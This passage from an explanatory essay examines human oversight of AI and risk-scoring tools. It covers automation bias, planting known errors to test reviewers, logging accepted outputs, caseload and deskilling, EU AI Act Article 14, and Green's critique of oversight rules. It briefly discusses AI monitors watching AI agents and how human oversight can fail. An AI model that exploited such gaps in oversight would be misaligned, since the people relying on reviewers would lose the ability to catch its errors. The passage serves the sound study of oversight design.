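Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), although the true effect could be small. No other safeguard discussed here has comparable support from a trial with physicians. The score covers all six cases, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from rejecting wrong advice. The traffic light seems the more likely cause because only it distinguished one recommendation from another, but no group received it by itself.

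The planted errors may also have been easier for the three models to spot than natural ones. GPT-5.1, one of the three, may well flag a mistake that researchers inserted into its recommendation, but it is probably less likely to flag its own mistake, since it generated that answer in the first place. The other two models may make the same mistake, in which case the light would be green for a wrong answer. Visible agreement made people accept more wrong advice in the experiments with decision trees and used cars, so a false green light could do more harm than no light.

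An organisation with simple models could build a similar light from how much its models disagree, or from how close a score is to its cut-off. It would first have to use past cases to check that outputs marked red are wrong more often than the others.

### Planting errors to see who catches them

Neely recommends that organisations mix known errors into the outputs reviewers check and measure how many they catch. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for companies where AI monitors watch AI agents and pass suspicious actions to people. It reports that nobody had yet run, or publicly shared, a comparable test of the human reviewers in that setting.

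A court can test whether judges catch wrong bail scores by showing a judge a score calculated from someone else's record, with the correct record in the file. Planting an error in the inputs is easier than identifying a wrong score from the outcome, because a defendant with a 30 per cent risk of missing court may miss it even if the score is right. A simple model is easier to check, since a judge who doubts a two-item score can add up the points herself in a few seconds. With a random forest, she could check the inputs but not recalculate the score by hand. The court should use closed cases for the test, or correct the score before anyone rules on it.

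The test also has to include correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. Suppose a judge sees 50 wrong scores and 50 right ones, and rejects 20 of the wrong ones and 3 of the right ones. If real scores are right 90 per cent of the time, then in 1,000 real cases she would correct 40 of the 100 errors but wrongly reject 54 of the 900 right scores, which lowers overall accuracy. Three rejections out of 50 is weak evidence for that conclusion, though, since her true rate of rejecting right scores could be anywhere from about 2 to 16 per cent. Pooling the results of several judges would give a firmer estimate for the court as a whole.

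Laboratory studies such as the flight experiment show that researchers can measure automation bias by planting errors, but they didn't test whether doing so regularly also reduces it. It plausibly could, since reviewers stop checking partly because errors are too rare to make the effort seem worthwhile, and planting errors makes them more common.

### Tracking what reviewers accept

Planted cases measure how reviewers handle artificial errors, so an organisation also needs records of real ones. A log of overrides omits the wrong outputs that reviewers accepted. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record, for each piece of work an AI system produces, whether a person reviewed it, what defects it had and whether those defects were found during the review or later. These records would show which defects reviewers missed.

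A hospital could keep the same kind of record for its score and reviewers. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a related proposal by a scholar named Price for experts to audit random samples of a medical AI system's work over time. Random sampling matters because a hospital that investigates only complaints and disasters will mostly see errors that were easy to notice.

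Some agencies already follow a recommendation to make staff justify overrides. Allegheny County has required a written justification and a supervisor's approval. This makes overriding more work than accepting, so it may discourage good overrides along with bad ones. Discouraging overrides could still raise accuracy in a court where most of the judges' overrides are mistakes. Asking for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including acceptances, would avoid pushing reviewers toward either choice.

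Records can also show that a model is failing when no individual reviewer would notice. Neely reports that the heart-sound researchers favour monitoring by the organisation because it can see patterns across thousands of decisions. If defendants with 3 points used to miss court 20 per cent of the time and now miss it 35 per cent of the time, a judge who sees a few of them a month probably can't tell, but a clerk can find the change in the court's records. The comparison covers only people the court released, so the clerk would also need to check whether the judges had changed whom they release.

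### Caseload and loss of skill

None of these safeguards helps if the reviewer has no time to use them. If a proper check takes ten minutes, a reviewer can finish at most 48 cases in eight hours. An organisation that assigns her 100 is forcing her, even if unintentionally, to skip or shorten most of the checks. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that productivity targets push officials towards routine acceptance, and recommends checking whether scrutiny is realistic under time pressure.

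There is little direct evidence that limiting caseload keeps reviewers from accepting wrong outputs. In the pathology study, a ten-second countdown didn't increase the number of right answers that participants abandoned after wrong advice. But the countdown tested time pressure within a single case, not the fatigue that may build up over a full day of cases.

A reviewer can also lose the ability to judge cases alone. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, even though the operator has to take over when something unusual happens. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this now applies to people who supervise AI agents. They cite studies that link long use of AI systems to weaker critical thinking and less vigilance. Much of that research concerns language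 models that do most of the work, so the danger may be smaller for a judge who still reads the file and sees one number beside it. In a situation closer to the reviewer's, Spatola found that people who had come to rely on a system that gave direct answers later missed even obvious errors.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to notice fatigue and preserving their skills in the field, but their paper doesn't test these measures. One way to preserve skill is to hide the model's output in a random share of cases, as the Dane County trial did for half of its hearings. If a score raises a judge's correct decisions from 70 to 76 in every 100, hiding it in one case in ten means 0.6 fewer correct decisions per 100. But the judge gets practice deciding without the score, and the court can keep measuring how much the score improves decisions, at least for outcomes it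 can observe.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the people in charge must be able to interpret the system's outputs, watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, and intervene in, override or disregard the outputs. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, explains that Articles 14 and 26(2) require hospitals to appoint qualified staff with the authority and technical means to do this.

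The duties have not yet taken effect. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and some of them to 2 August 2028. They also may not cover every design described here, since a points score that a clerk adds up on paper might not count as an AI system.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. The physicians in both ChatGPT trials had been trained to evaluate AI output, yet flawed advice still lowered their scores in the first trial. A hospital could meet a duty to train its staff without ever learning whether they catch errors. The guide for healthcare facilities recommends "explainability dashboards" as good practice, though the Act doesn't require them. The apartment experiments suggest caution, because seeing how a model worked sometimes made people worse at correcting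 it. Planting errors would be more informative than a dashboard, since it would measure whether staff catch them, which is the purpose of the legal requirement.

### Can an oversight rule make a bad tool look safe?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such rules can do harm. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. His argument runs as follows:

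1. These policies permit risky algorithms on the condition that a person can correct them.
2. Most evidence suggests that people can't do so reliably.
3. The condition therefore reassures the public without removing the risk, and governments adopt tools they would otherwise have had to improve or reject.
4. When a tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the output.

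Green's main example is a Wisconsin case about the risk-scoring tool COMPAS. The state's supreme court let judges consider COMPAS scores in sentencing so long as they used their own discretion, and required a list of warnings about the tool's flaws. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the score is useful only if it can change sentences, and in that case it needs to be good enough to do so.

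Human review can shift blame onto the reviewers. In Detroit, police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a false facial-recognition match, and the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. But the chief had also said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and he and the vendors had more say than the detectives over whether the police used it.

The second step is the most open to dispute. Reviewers do badly on average in bail and hiring, but call screeners in Allegheny County noticed faulty scores. In a later randomised trial, children had fewer injuries when workers could see a risk score. Oversight seems to work in some settings, so assuming that it always fails would be as careless as the assumption Green criticises.

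Another argument for keeping the reviewer doesn't depend on average accuracy. Without a reviewer, nobody can hear the defendant's side, treat an unusual case as an exception, or respond to a decisive fact the model lacks, such as a broken leg. Green accepts much of this. He opposes letting governments rely on algorithms alone and wants decisions to respond to individual circumstances. But he argues that a formal requirement for human review may provide none of these protections. For example, a judge with five minutes and a score may not give the defendant a real hearing.

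Green would require an agency to justify the tool in writing before using it, with evidence that the tool improves decisions and that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to approve. This puts the burden on the agency, which can choose a better model. It could also delay useful tools, because an agency may be unable to show that its reviewers improve on a model until they have worked with it for some time. A limited trial with planted errors could provide that evidence before full use.

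His argument is strongest when an organisation appoints a reviewer because it doesn't trust the model's ordinary outputs. A reviewer who catches only a minority of errors won't make such a model safe. The argument is weaker when the model has passed its tests and the reviewer is there to notice rare facts and uphold the person's right to a hearing. In that case, the organisation should judge the reviewer partly by how she does these two tasks, and give her enough time for them.
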